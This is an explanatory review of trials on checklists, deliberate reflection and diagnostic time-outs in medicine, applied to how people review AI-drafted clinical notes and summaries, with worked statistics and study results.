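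These thresholds rest partly on the two small differences that might be due to chance. If an incomplete list does no harm, a list is better than no aid however rarely it contains the answer. But the harm could also be larger than estimated. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimated a gain of 23 points from a complete list and a loss of 3 from an incomplete one, but the 95% confidence interval for the loss extends to 15 points. With a loss that large, a list would have to contain the answer more than about 39% of the time (0.15/0.38) to be better than no aid.

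Ely's target of 99% is far above any of these figures, but a card for a common complaint that meets it may still cover a much smaller share of the patients whom doctors misdiagnose, if unusual conditions cause many of the mistakes. The calculation also weights all errors equally and leaves out the time a checklist takes. Students took 53 seconds longer per case with a complete list than with no aid, and 81 seconds longer with an incomplete one, perhaps because they were looking for an answer that wasn't there.

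A checklist's coverage is harder to judge in AI review than in diagnosis. Textbooks describe the causes of breathlessness, and those causes don't change much from year to year. An organisation that adopts a new AI system may have little idea what errors to expect, and an update could make last year's list out of date.

Kämmer and colleagues suggest that software could help by producing a shorter list and revising it as test results come in. Wolf Hautz, who worked on the Berlin experiment, later led a trial of diagnostic software with emergency patients, published in 2025. In the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, Hautz concluded that the AI available at the time would not solve the problem. Newer systems may produce more complete lists, but they would have to meet the same kind of threshold.

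### A direct comparison on ECGs

Kämmer's team compared a content checklist with a single instruction, not with a full process checklist. *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of checklist directly. The participants were 40 first-year residents, whom the researchers treated as novices, and 21 more experienced trainees, mostly in cardiology. All of them watched a lesson on reading ECGs and a talk on diagnostic error.

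The researchers then randomly assigned them to a process checklist, a content checklist or no checklist. The process checklist had questions about whether the reader had been comprehensive and whether a bias had affected their judgement, and it named five biases. The content checklist listed six features to inspect: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischaemia and intervals. People in the third group were told only to check their interpretation carefully. Everyone practised on six ECGs and saw the correct answers.

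In the test, participants read 20 ECGs, each with a line or two about the patient. They wrote an interpretation of each ECG, then checked it on a new screen using the method they had practised, and could revise it. The researchers had chosen ten of the ECGs to provoke bias. Five showed more than one important problem, to tempt readers into stopping after the first. The other five came with a plausible but wrong suggestion. In one of these, a triage nurse was worried about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, when the ECG showed a normal rhythm with some extra beats. Participants reading these five were in much the same position as a reviewer who starts from an AI's answer.

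Readers made 0.67 errors per ECG on the ordinary cases, 1.08 on those with a wrong suggestion and 1.82 on those with several problems. The last figure probably exaggerates the effect of bias, since there is more to miss on an ECG with more diagnoses. Conditions strongly favoured the process checklist, because it named the biases in the cases and its users had just practised spotting them. Even so, they did not make statistically significantly fewer errors on the biased cases than the other readers.

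The content checklist did no better. Averaged over all 20 ECGs, novices made about 1.7 errors per ECG without a checklist and about 1.4 with either kind. Experienced trainees made about 0.6 in all three groups. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. If the small gain among novices is real, it may have come from the extra structure, whatever its content.

Participants also changed very little when they checked their work. They revised 97 of 1,220 interpretations, or 8%, the same share as the residents in Monteiro's second-look experiment. The revised interpretations averaged 1.87 errors before the changes and 1.86 after. Sibbald and colleagues point out that recognising a bias doesn't correct an error unless the reader also knows the right answer.

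The checklist may work less well when used from the start, before a first impression has formed. Sibbald and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who went through the features of an ECG systematically, without first forming a hypothesis, made more errors.

Norman was one of the researchers on this study, and its result fits poorly with his account of error as well as with Croskerry's. If errors come from knowledge that a doctor lacks or fails to recall, a content checklist should help. A possible reply is that this checklist supplied very little knowledge. Anyone trained in ECGs knows to look at the rate and rhythm, and the word "ischaemia" doesn't help a reader who can't recognise the pattern.

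### Other trials of content checklists

Content checklists did better in other trials. AHRQ's table of results includes an earlier study by Sibbald's group in which cardiology trainees averaged 0.39 errors with an ECG checklist and 1.04 without. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found a benefit because its ECGs were more complex, so readers had more errors to correct. The table also includes a trial by Kok and colleagues, in which medical students detected 50.1% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays with a checklist and 41.9% without.

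Difficulty mattered in another comparison that AHRQ describes, in which Japanese medical students gave their first impressions of five written cases. They then revised their diagnoses after reading a process checklist and again after reading a content checklist of possible diagnoses, with the order varying by group. In the group that saw the process checklist first, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 60% to 62%, then to 67% with the content checklist. In the group that saw the content checklist first, it rose from 53% to 59%, then to 60% with the process checklist. Most of the improvement in both groups came with the content checklist.

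Students improved only on the difficult cases. On the easy ones, they did worse after reading the list of diagnoses than they had on first impression. A list of possible faults could likewise lead reviewers to reject sound output, especially if their AI system is usually right, because most of what they see will resemble the easy cases. The risk may be modest, since no doctor in Iowa abandoned a correct diagnosis and the checklist did not make the Rotterdam residents do worse on normal ECGs.

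Overall, AHRQ considers content checklists more promising than process checklists, but the evidence is thin. Reviews that pool trials of ways to reduce diagnostic error generally report small to medium gains in accuracy.

### Supplying the missing candidate

The Berlin experiment shows most clearly how a content checklist can help, by suggesting the right diagnosis to students who would otherwise have missed it. Students had to include the right diagnosis in their own list of possibilities and then choose it over the others. Those with a complete checklist listed the right diagnosis in 89% of cases, compared with 69% for students who were only told to list alternatives, a statistically significant difference. Students with the checklist didn't write longer lists (3.4 diagnoses, compared with 3.7), and they didn't order more tests or more relevant ones.

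Students who only had to list alternatives often failed at the second step, choosing the right one. They listed the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but gave it as their final answer in only 53%, so in at least 16% of cases they listed it and chose another. Requiring them to list more alternatives would not have fixed those errors.

The same comparison suggests how an incomplete checklist might do harm, if it does any. Students with an incomplete list thought of the right diagnosis about as often as students who had only the instruction, 66% of the time. But they chose it less often, and in at least 23% of cases they wrote it down but didn't choose it. The 17 printed diagnoses may have looked more credible than one the student had thought of alone.

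The Iowa doctors fit this pattern too. They considered nearly twice as many diagnoses as their colleagues, but the card supplied a diagnosis the doctor had missed in only one patient. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of a forced differential. If a manager requires reviewers to enter three alternatives before they approve an output, the reviewers may still not think of the right one, or may not recognise it when they see it.

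An AI-drafted note about a painful foot might omit the patient's remark that the other foot doesn't hurt. The process question "Is anything missing?" helps the doctor checking the note only if they already suspect an omission. A checklist item such as "symptoms the patient said they did not have" points to the missing remark, but someone can write that item only after learning that the AI tends to leave such remarks out.

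## Structured reflection and disease knowledge

Structured reflection can uncover an omission that no checklist covers. The doctor asks what findings a patient with the suspected disease should have, and looks for any that are missing. A doctor who knows that neuropathy usually affects both feet would notice that the AI's draft mentions only one, and could ask the patient about the other.

Structured reflection means writing down the evidence for and against a first diagnosis and its alternatives, then ranking the diagnoses. Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed the most studied version, which they call deliberate reflection.

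### The procedure step by step

Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, give instructions that amount to six steps:

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be there if the diagnosis is right, but aren't.
5. Suppose the first diagnosis is wrong, name an alternative, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. Do the same for any further alternatives.
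6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

Their example is a 48-year-old man who came to an emergency department after a sudden attack of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness on the stairs. He had had two similar attacks that month, both during physical work, and each had passed within a few hours. He had smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years, had no allergies, and had lost his father to a heart attack at 60. He was wheezing and his blood oxygen was low, but his chest X-ray was normal. A fourth-year medical student filled in the table, shortened here:

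| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, chest tightness, attacks after exercise | Late onset, no allergies, no family history of asthma | Prolonged breathing out, use of extra muscles to breathe | 1 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Long history of smoking, middle age, wheezing | Breathlessness and cough that come and go | Persistent cough, sputum | 3 |
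| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, chest tightness, ECG findings | Normal X-ray, normal breathing rate | Coughing up blood, risk factors for a clot | 2 |

The student kept asthma as the final answer, but now had three written reasons to doubt it. The table has no row for heart disease, even though the patient, a former heavy smoker with this family history, had chest tightness on exertion. In structured reflection, the student has to think of the alternatives, whereas a content checklist lists them.

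### The 2010 experiment on availability bias

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede's group tested whether reflection could counter availability bias. In Rotterdam, 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents first judged the diagnoses given for six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases by quick, intuitive reasoning. Four of these resembled cases they had just seen but had different diagnoses. Finally, the residents diagnosed those four again using structured reflection.

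Second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. They also gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it. Reflection raised their look-alike score to 2.03, which recovered three-quarters of the loss.

The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the other cases. More experienced residents may rely more on recognising familiar patterns, but with 18 people in each year the reversal could also be chance. Reflection also raised the first-year residents' score, to 2.31. Since it helped people who had not been misled by the earlier cases, it may improve answers in general rather than undo a bias specifically. Every resident used the procedure, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of a second attempt with more time.

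In an accompanying editorial, two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and John Wong, addressed the time that reflection takes. They wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" and that the study didn't show how to tell when a useful mental shortcut has become a harmful bias, according to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010).

A less direct reminder of a disease can also mislead doctors. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry for one of two diseases. Six hours later they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled that disease and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection restored accuracy to the unbiased level. The bias is hard to produce reliably, though. Staal and colleagues followed the 2010 method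 with more than three times as many residents and failed to produce it.

### A null result in medical students

In 2018, Lambe and colleagues found no benefit from guided reflection (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). They randomly assigned 186 fourth- and fifth-year students to one of three groups, all given the same four written cases. One group gave only a first impression. The other two filled in a reflection table, which asked one group for two alternative diagnoses and the other for six.

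The first-impression group got 47% of the diagnoses right. The students who reflected on two alternatives went from 49% to 42%, and those asked for six went from 45% to 41%. The differences between the three groups' final scores were not statistically significant. If anything, the reflecting students' answers got worse, since they corrected 30 wrong diagnoses but abandoned 40 right ones.

The reflecting students wrote the right diagnosis somewhere in the table in 70% to 72% of cases, but in nearly 30% of cases they wrote it down and chose another. Lack of alternatives was therefore not the main problem. Asking for six alternatives didn't help, and students in that group came up with only three on average.

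### Why the results differ

The students may have known too little to judge between the diagnoses they had listed. *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) had found that reflection helped with complex cases but made no difference on simple ones. Mamede and Schmidt also describe a later experiment that compared residents with students. Reflection improved the residents' accuracy by more than 35% on complex cases but not on simple ones. The students improved on simple cases but did worse on complex ones than when they answered intuitively.

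So reflection seems to help when a case is hard enough for the first impression to fail and the doctor knows enough to do better. Lambe's students got fewer than half the cases right on first impression, and they may not have known enough to diagnose many of them.

In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) found a benefit in students that fits this explanation. They showed 12 images of skin conditions to 61 final-year students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to give a first diagnosis, then spent three and a half minutes either reflecting on it or looking for medical terms in a word puzzle. Those who reflected got 49.7% right in the end, and the others got 38.4%. The scores were 77% and 60% on the six easier images, and 23% and 17% on the harder ones, where the difference could be chance.

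The gap of 11 percentage points overstates the benefit, because the reflecting group was already five points ahead on its first answers. That group gained about four points from first answer to last, while the puzzle group lost two. Reflection also did not bring the students' confidence significantly closer to their accuracy.

Timing may also have mattered. The Rotterdam residents had to answer quickly before they reflected, which left room for reflection to improve their answers. Lambe and colleagues suggest that their students, as novices, may have reasoned carefully even when asked for a first impression. That could explain why reflection added nothing, but it wouldn't explain a fall in accuracy, if there was one.

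Mamede and Schmidt think the order of the steps also matters. They discuss a study by Ilgen and colleagues of almost 400 clinicians, in which the reflection group listed their three most likely diagnoses before weighing the evidence for any of them. This did not improve their accuracy. Mamede and Schmidt argue that alternatives should emerge one at a time, as the doctor notices findings that don't fit the first diagnosis.

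Later work by their group makes it doubtful that such details matter much. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) found that reflection improved accuracy on difficult cases whatever kind of evidence the doctors looked for. Mamede and Schmidt accept that making people go through a case again can work as well as the full procedure. But a second look barely helped the residents in Monteiro's experiment, so it doesn't work reliably either.

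Mamede and Schmidt point out that most of the favourable evidence comes from their own research programme. Lambe's and Ilgen's independent groups found no benefit, but at least one other outside group found one among fourth-year students taking a practical examination.

### "Immunising" residents with disease knowledge

Reflection can also train physicians for later cases. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested this in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* with 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. The researchers wanted to teach discriminating features, the findings that help distinguish a disease from similar ones.

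In the two-hour first phase, the researchers randomly assigned residents to train on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents diagnosed written cases and filled in a reflection table for each. They underlined findings that several of the diagnoses shared, circled those that belonged to only one, and listed the discriminating features. They then compared their tables with versions completed by four expert internists and marked the features they had missed.

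A week later the residents returned for what they believed were two unrelated studies. In the first, they judged how likely the diagnoses given for five cases were to be correct. One of these, the biasing case, was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. In the second, the residents diagnosed three new cases that resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three that resembled hepatitis, but all six were other diseases.

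Every resident had trained on one group of diseases but not the other, so each contributed both trained and untrained results. The average scores, out of 1, were:

| Training | After a similar-looking biasing case | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the other diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

After a biasing case, training raised accuracy by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). Without a biasing case, the difference was 0.05, which could easily be chance. Untrained residents wrongly gave the biasing diagnosis for 20% of the look-alike cases, compared with 10% for trained residents.

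The comparison group did the same exercise on other diseases, so practice at reflecting can't explain the result. The protection was specific to the diseases the residents had studied. They still got more than half the cases wrong. The test used new cases of diseases from the training, so it doesn't show how far the protection extends. The researchers doubt that one session would have a lasting effect and expect doctors to need repeated "doses", but they tested only a one-week interval.

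### Knowledge as a predictor of bias

A follow-up experiment in Rotterdam, described in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, looked at differences in what residents already knew. In it, 62 residents saw biasing cases and then diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled the biasing cases. Afterwards they took a rapid test on the diseases from the new cases. For each disease, they saw 24 findings one at a time and had up to two seconds to decide whether each belonged to it. The researchers split the residents into two equal groups by their scores on the discriminating findings.

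The residents with more knowledge gave the biasing diagnosis in about 9% of the look-alike cases (an average of 0.35 out of four), compared with about 24% (0.97 out of four) for those with less. Both groups took about 80 seconds per case, so the better-informed residents didn't avoid the error by thinking for longer. The groups also had similar years of practice and reported similar experience with the diseases. A hospital choosing people to review AI output might therefore learn more from a short knowledge test like this one than from their seniority.

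This evidence is weaker than the Brazilian trial's because the researchers did not assign residents to have more or less knowledge. Residents who scored well may have differed in other ways, and working through the cases could have affected their performance on the test that followed. The biasing cases also had no significant effect across all the residents. Even in the less knowledgeable group, the rise in biased answers after a biasing case was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

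### Support for the knowledge explanation

Someone who sees bias as the main problem could still argue that training in reflection teaches a better way of thinking. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) tested whether doctors would adopt the procedure as a habit. Residents in general practice studied three worked examples and then explained the method on video to an imaginary colleague, while a control group only diagnosed cases. One to three weeks later, both groups thought aloud as they diagnosed four new cases without being told to reflect.

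Most of the residents whose videos recorded properly could describe the procedure perfectly, but they didn't use it noticeably more than the control group. Contrary evidence, missing findings and alternative diagnoses made up 31% of the points they raised, compared with 29% in the control group. They were no slower, and their accuracy of 0.59 did not differ significantly from the control group's 0.51. Only 56 of the original 99 residents completed both sessions, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The control group may also have been reflecting already, since the cases were hard and thinking aloud encourages reflection.

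This result and the Brazilian trial together favour Norman's account over Croskerry's. Comparing particular diseases protected residents a week later, while learning the steps as a general method had no detectable effect.

But knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In Brazil, the residents who had not trained on a group of diseases scored 0.36 on cases of those diseases when they hadn't seen a biasing case and 0.24 when they had. A single misleading case can't have removed any of their knowledge. The Rotterdam residents in 2010 improved when they reflected, although nobody had told them anything new, so they must have had knowledge they didn't use the first time.

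Most plausibly, a recent case brings the wrong diagnosis to mind, and the doctor can reject it only by knowing the features that distinguish it from the right one. Reflection gives the doctor another chance to recall those features, but it can't help someone who never learned them.

### What reflection costs

Reflection takes much longer than ordinary diagnosis. The Brazilian students spent three and a half minutes on each skin image, and Lambe's students had up to 15 minutes per case. At three and a half minutes each, 300 AI outputs would take 17.5 hours. Reviewers would have to save reflection for doubtful cases, but the residents in Monteiro's experiment were poor at identifying their own errors.

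The full procedure also produces a written record. With three candidate diagnoses, the reviewer fills in nine boxes before ranking anything. A colleague could check that record later, which is an advantage over a ticked box. But there is evidence that a second pass can work just as well, which suggests that the writing itself may not be what helps.

With training, much of the effort comes before the work begins. Reviewers could do the equivalent by comparing sound and faulty AI drafts that look alike, then studying an expert's marked-up versions. In the Brazilian trial, four internists had to agree on the model answers, and each two-hour session covered only one group of related diseases.

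Either way, whoever checks has to know the field. The administrator with the brain-scan summary could copy findings from it into the "for" column, but would not know what to write under "expected but absent".

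## The average effect across trials and use on real wards

The trials described so far disagree, and most were too small to detect a modest benefit. A meta-analysis helps with small sample sizes by combining many trials into one estimate. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* for tools that doctors could use while diagnosing, excluding those meant for teaching. They found 29 controlled studies with 2,732 participants, both students and medical professionals.

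The results varied more than chance would explain, with an I² (roughly the share of variation between studies that reflects real differences) of 70%. Three studies had let participants train with the tool before measuring its effect. Without them, I² fell to 38%, and the pooled effect was a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), which the researchers call small but clinically important. This estimate therefore applies to people who receive a tool without practising on it first, and an organisation that lets its reviewers practise might get a different result.

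No type of tool did significantly better than another, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, because dividing 26 studies by type leaves few of each. The Berlin experiment, in which a printed list helped far more than an instruction to list alternatives, suggests that the type can matter a good deal. Laura Zwaan, who worked on the meta-analysis, draws the same distinction in her lecture slides, *Diagnostic reasoning and diagnostic error*. She says that general checklists and teaching about bias have little or no effect, and that knowledge is what counts.

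In support, Zwaan cites a study that compared 1,410 examination scores for diagnostic knowledge with the outcomes of 48,632 patient visits. Doctors in the top third had 2.9 fewer patient deaths per 1,000 visits than doctors in the bottom third. Doctors who know more may also differ in other ways, but few studies in this field have looked at deaths.

### What an effect of 0.20 means

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. *How big a sample do I need?*, a chapter of an online statistics book, shows how heavily two groups' scores overlap when the effect is 0.4 or less. At a g of 0.20, a randomly chosen doctor with a tool would outscore a randomly chosen doctor without one only about 56% of the time.

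A common way to turn g into a change in accuracy is to multiply it by π/√3, or about 1.81. This gives the natural logarithm of an odds ratio (OR):

ln(OR) = 0.20 × 1.81 ≈ 0.36, so OR ≈ 1.44

A doctor who is right 50% of the time has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.44 makes them 1.44 to 1, or 59%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which become about 5.8 to 1, or 85%. Across the confidence interval, the first doctor's accuracy ranges from 55% to 63%, and the second's from 83% to 87%.

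The formula assumes that doctors get a case right when an underlying quantity, such as how strongly they favour the correct diagnosis, passes a threshold. It also assumes that this quantity follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with the same spread in both groups, and that the tool raises it by a fifth of a standard deviation.

The assumption about the size of the rise is doubtful. In most of the trials described earlier, each participant diagnosed several cases and the researchers compared average scores. Averages vary less than single answers, so a g of 0.20, a fifth of a standard deviation, is a smaller gain in percentage points. If someone had a 50% chance of being right on each of 20 cases, luck alone would give their score a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If real differences between doctors bring that to 15 points, a g of 0.20 means a gain of three points. For cases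 that doctors get right half the time, the average benefit is probably between three and nine points.

An effect this small helps explain why so many individual trials found no effect. A trial that compares two separate groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.20. The SLOW trial and Lambe's 2018 trial of guided reflection were far smaller.

### A more favourable review

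Two years before the 2018 trial, Lambe had been more hopeful. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed 28 studies and called guided reflection the most consistently successful approach. They also reported that cognitive forcing strategies improved accuracy. (Oddly, they too give a total of 2,732 participants. This may be a coincidence.)

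The reviews differ partly because they addressed different questions. Lambe and colleagues thought there were too few studies of each kind to pool, and only four papers reported effect sizes. They looked instead at how consistently studies found some benefit, and all five studies of reflection did. A tool can show some benefit in every study and still have a small average effect.

The meta-analysis also covered later studies, up to October 2021, whereas Lambe and colleagues finished searching in February 2015. Four of the five reflection studies came from overlapping teams, and Lambe and colleagues asked for new teams to repeat the work. Lambe's own attempt, the 2018 trial, found no benefit.

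Their finding on cognitive forcing doesn't support the training Croskerry proposed, because it rests on three studies that gave participants an instruction at the moment of diagnosis. In two, participants did better when told to consider alternatives. In the third, a warning about misleading details had no effect, and accuracy improved only when participants reconsidered the case with the misleading detail removed. Reviewers of AI can't do that unless they already know which detail is misleading.

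Lambe and colleagues concluded there was "modest evidence" for recommending these methods to educators. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, goes further in its summary of the review and suggests using the methods more widely to improve diagnosis. But only one of the 28 studies in the review tested a tool in a hospital.

### Time-outs on the ward

The tool that hospitals have most often tried in practice is the diagnostic time-out, a planned pause in which clinicians reconsider a working diagnosis. Garber, Garabedian and colleagues (2023), in *Developing, pilot testing, and refining requirements for 3 EHR-integrated interventions*, describe a version from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It has five steps:

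1. Name the main working diagnosis.
2. Identify what fits it and what doesn't, including unexpected responses to treatment.
3. Discuss alternatives, and check whether anyone has ruled out the dangerous ones.
4. Look for gaps in the diagnostic process, go back over the history with the patient and others, and consider further tests.
5. Tell the patient about any remaining uncertainty and record it.

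Clinicians spent two to three minutes on each simulated case. The second and third steps are a short form of structured reflection. The fourth adds the chance to gather new information, which experiments with written cases left out.

On a real ward, a tool can fail because doctors don't use it, or because it doesn't improve the diagnosis when they do. Laboratory trials mostly test for the second problem, since participants have to use the tool to finish the experiment.

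Researchers at a large American teaching hospital designed optional aids for doctors admitting new patients, but had a problem with doctors not using them. The researchers had spent hundreds of hours watching medical teams work before designing the aids. Their pilot included 37 doctors and 160 patients, and 27 of the doctors worked a total of 44 shifts with the aids available.

The aid doctors used most was a breathing exercise, which they did on 50% of those shifts. They worked behind a privacy screen on 43% and used a diagnostic checklist on 39%. The aid they used least was an app that suggested further diagnoses, which they opened on only three shifts (7%). Of the aids, the app was the most similar to the printed list that helped students in Berlin.

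With the aids available, doctors were no more confident than before and recorded about as many possible diagnoses, though they ordered more laboratory tests. The pilot didn't measure errors. In interviews, some doctors said the checklist came too late in their work or was too basic. One said it covered what third-year medical students learn.

Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reboot*, had the same difficulty at a hospital in Illinois. For three months, senior residents recorded 25 patients whose diagnosis was still uncertain after 24 hours. For the next three months, they were supposed to work through a reflection tool for each such patient, which took about 20 minutes, and they recorded only seven. The number of puzzling patients may have fallen by chance, but most of the residents said they had thought of using the tool and hadn't had time. Others said they had forgotten,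 had seen no suitable patients or did the same thing subconsciously.

Six of the seven patients who received the tool got a new leading diagnosis, compared with 13 of the 25 earlier patients. After adjustment for age and sex, the difference almost disappeared (p = 0.82). Some of the new diagnoses refined the old ones, such as a change from pneumonia to aspiration pneumonia.

### A time-out built into health records

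A time-out might be harder to overlook if it is built into software that doctors already use. The Boston hospital linked the five steps of its time-out to patients' electronic records, along with a score for the risk of diagnostic error and a questionnaire for patients. In *An EHR integrated intervention to prevent diagnostic errors in acute care*, Garber, Lam and colleagues compared 339 cases from before the change with 336 from after it.

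The estimated error rate fell from 20.9% to 16.5%. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.84, but its confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.47 (p = 0.54), so the true effect could be a large improvement or a considerable worsening. Garber, Lam and colleagues found fewer harmful errors among high-risk patients in an analysis done afterwards. The pandemic also weakened the comparison, because it separated the two periods and changed the mix of patients. The doctors who judged whether each case contained an error had taken part in the programme and may have wanted it to work.

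The researchers sampled patients whether or not anyone had done a time-out for them. This is the right way to measure what a hospital gains overall, but it doesn't separate time-outs that fail to prevent errors from time-outs that doctors never do. Suppose a time-out prevents a quarter of errors when doctors do one, and they do one for 40% of patients. Errors then fall by only a tenth, for example from 20% to 18%. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 6,000 patients in each period. A hospital with an unclear result like this one can't tell whether it needs to improve the time-out or get doctors to use it more often.

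### Who chooses the cases

Nobody can do a time-out for every patient, so someone has to choose which patients get one. *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) describes how nurses on a 48-bed ward at a children's hospital in Cincinnati learned about time-outs and had standard prompts to help them choose suitable patients. In another pilot, eight doctors who treated children in hospital chose the cases themselves over 12 months, mostly by intuition.

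*Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* reports a pilot that used a rule to select cases for a diagnostic pause. Researchers at a primary care clinic searched appointment records for patients who had made two urgent visits within two weeks. Two days after the second visit, they emailed the clinician a short form asking for the working diagnosis, the features against it and any change of plan. The clinicians volunteered and received $10 per patient.

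| Pilot | Who chose the cases | Time-outs done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, adults | Residents, if the diagnosis was uncertain | 7 in three months | New plan in all 7 |
| Cincinnati, children | Nurses | 13 in six months | Further tests in 46%, and more urgent care for two patients |
| Eight hospital doctors, children | Doctors, mostly by intuition | Not comparable | New action in every case |
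| Primary care clinic | A rule based on repeat visits | 82 of 135 requested | New action in 13% |

Clinicians changed course far more often when they had picked the case themselves. But they tend to pick cases that already worry them, and might well have acted on those anyway. In Illinois, 80% of the uncertain cases got a new plan even during the months without the tool. The two children's pilots had no such comparison, so we can't tell how much the time-out added. Ordering a further test also doesn't mean that the diagnosis was corrected.

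Letting the treating doctor decide whether to call a time-out creates a more serious problem, because a doctor who has reached premature closure sees no reason to ask for one. The man with the painful foot would probably never have had a time-out. Garber and colleagues warn that patients with several risk factors could "slip through the cracks" when an overconfident clinician sees no uncertainty.

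A nurse may notice a problem that the doctor has stopped looking for. In Cincinnati, 28% of 90 nurses said that at least one of their patients in the previous eight weeks would have benefited from a time-out, but the ward then averaged one time-out every two weeks. Several nurses may have been thinking of the same patient, but they probably saw more occasions for a time-out than they acted on.

A rule can flag a patient whose doctor has no doubts, provided it uses the right information. The early version of the Boston risk score counted factors such as a language barrier, recent visits and three or more specialists on the case. Experts who reviewed ten test patients agreed with the score in seven. In six, they thought the risk was rising while the score stayed the same. One of these six was a 65-year-old man with unexplained abdominal pain, whom the score rated as low risk although he got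 worse and died during a 12-day stay. The team then revised the score to account for new information during a patient's stay.

Pausing to reconsider a diagnosis doesn't always help, even when the case is well chosen. In the primary care pilot, clinicians wrote down features that didn't fit the working diagnosis in 59% of the completed forms, but they planned something new in only 13%. Six months later, the final diagnosis differed from the working one in 11 patients. Such changes were not significantly more common when the clinician had planned something new. One patient thought to have muscular back pain turned out to have cancer that had spread. Clinicians filled in the form six days after the visit on average, and many would have preferred an alert during the visit.

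Organisations that use AI must also decide which outputs deserve a closer look. Reviewers who choose for themselves will tend to pick outputs that already seem odd, and may approve the fluent note about the painful foot. Software could instead select outputs by a rule and hold them until the reviewer completes a time-out. Reviewers could then no longer skip the time-out, but they could still click through its steps without thinking, as participants in the SLOW trial may have done.

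## How checking a model's output differs from diagnosing a patient

Most of the trials so far tested people who had to work out a diagnosis themselves. A reviewer is given the model's answer and must decide whether to accept it, which changes what a pause or a checklist can do.

Suppose a doctor is sending a woman home after five days in hospital with pneumonia. An AI system has drafted the discharge summary, which tells her family doctor what happened and which medicines she should take. One line gives her dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, as 1,000 mg twice a day, "increased because of worsening diabetes control". She actually took 500 mg twice a day throughout her stay, and the team meant to keep her on that dose because her kidneys work poorly and the drug can build up. On the second day a doctor had noted that the dose might go up later, and the draft wrongly lists that possible increase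 as a decision.

The patient is fictional, but the false reason comes from a published test of AI summaries, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. One summary gave worsening diabetes control as the reason for an increase in medication. A clinician who read the full record found that the dose was raised because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test for diabetes control.

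### What the reviewer has to work with

A doctor making a diagnosis has to produce an answer, whereas a reviewer can leave the model's answer unchanged. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%.

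In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to the discharge example. Ten residents edited summaries of hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or an AI system had written them. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. They changed 45% of the text in the doctors' summaries and 31% in the AI drafts. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and judged the doctor's version freer of false statements in 26% of comparisons and the AI's in 9.5%.

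The AI drafts came from 2023 models and may have contained more false statements to begin with, so the residents weren't necessarily less careful with them. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) adds that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may be too short to detect subtle errors.

Reviewers also see far more items. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 AI-drafted notes in two months, or about 240 each, and formally evaluated 4.7% of them. Someone reviewing an AI agent may have to follow its plans and intermediate steps as well as its final output. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce this material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that these people also have their own work to do.

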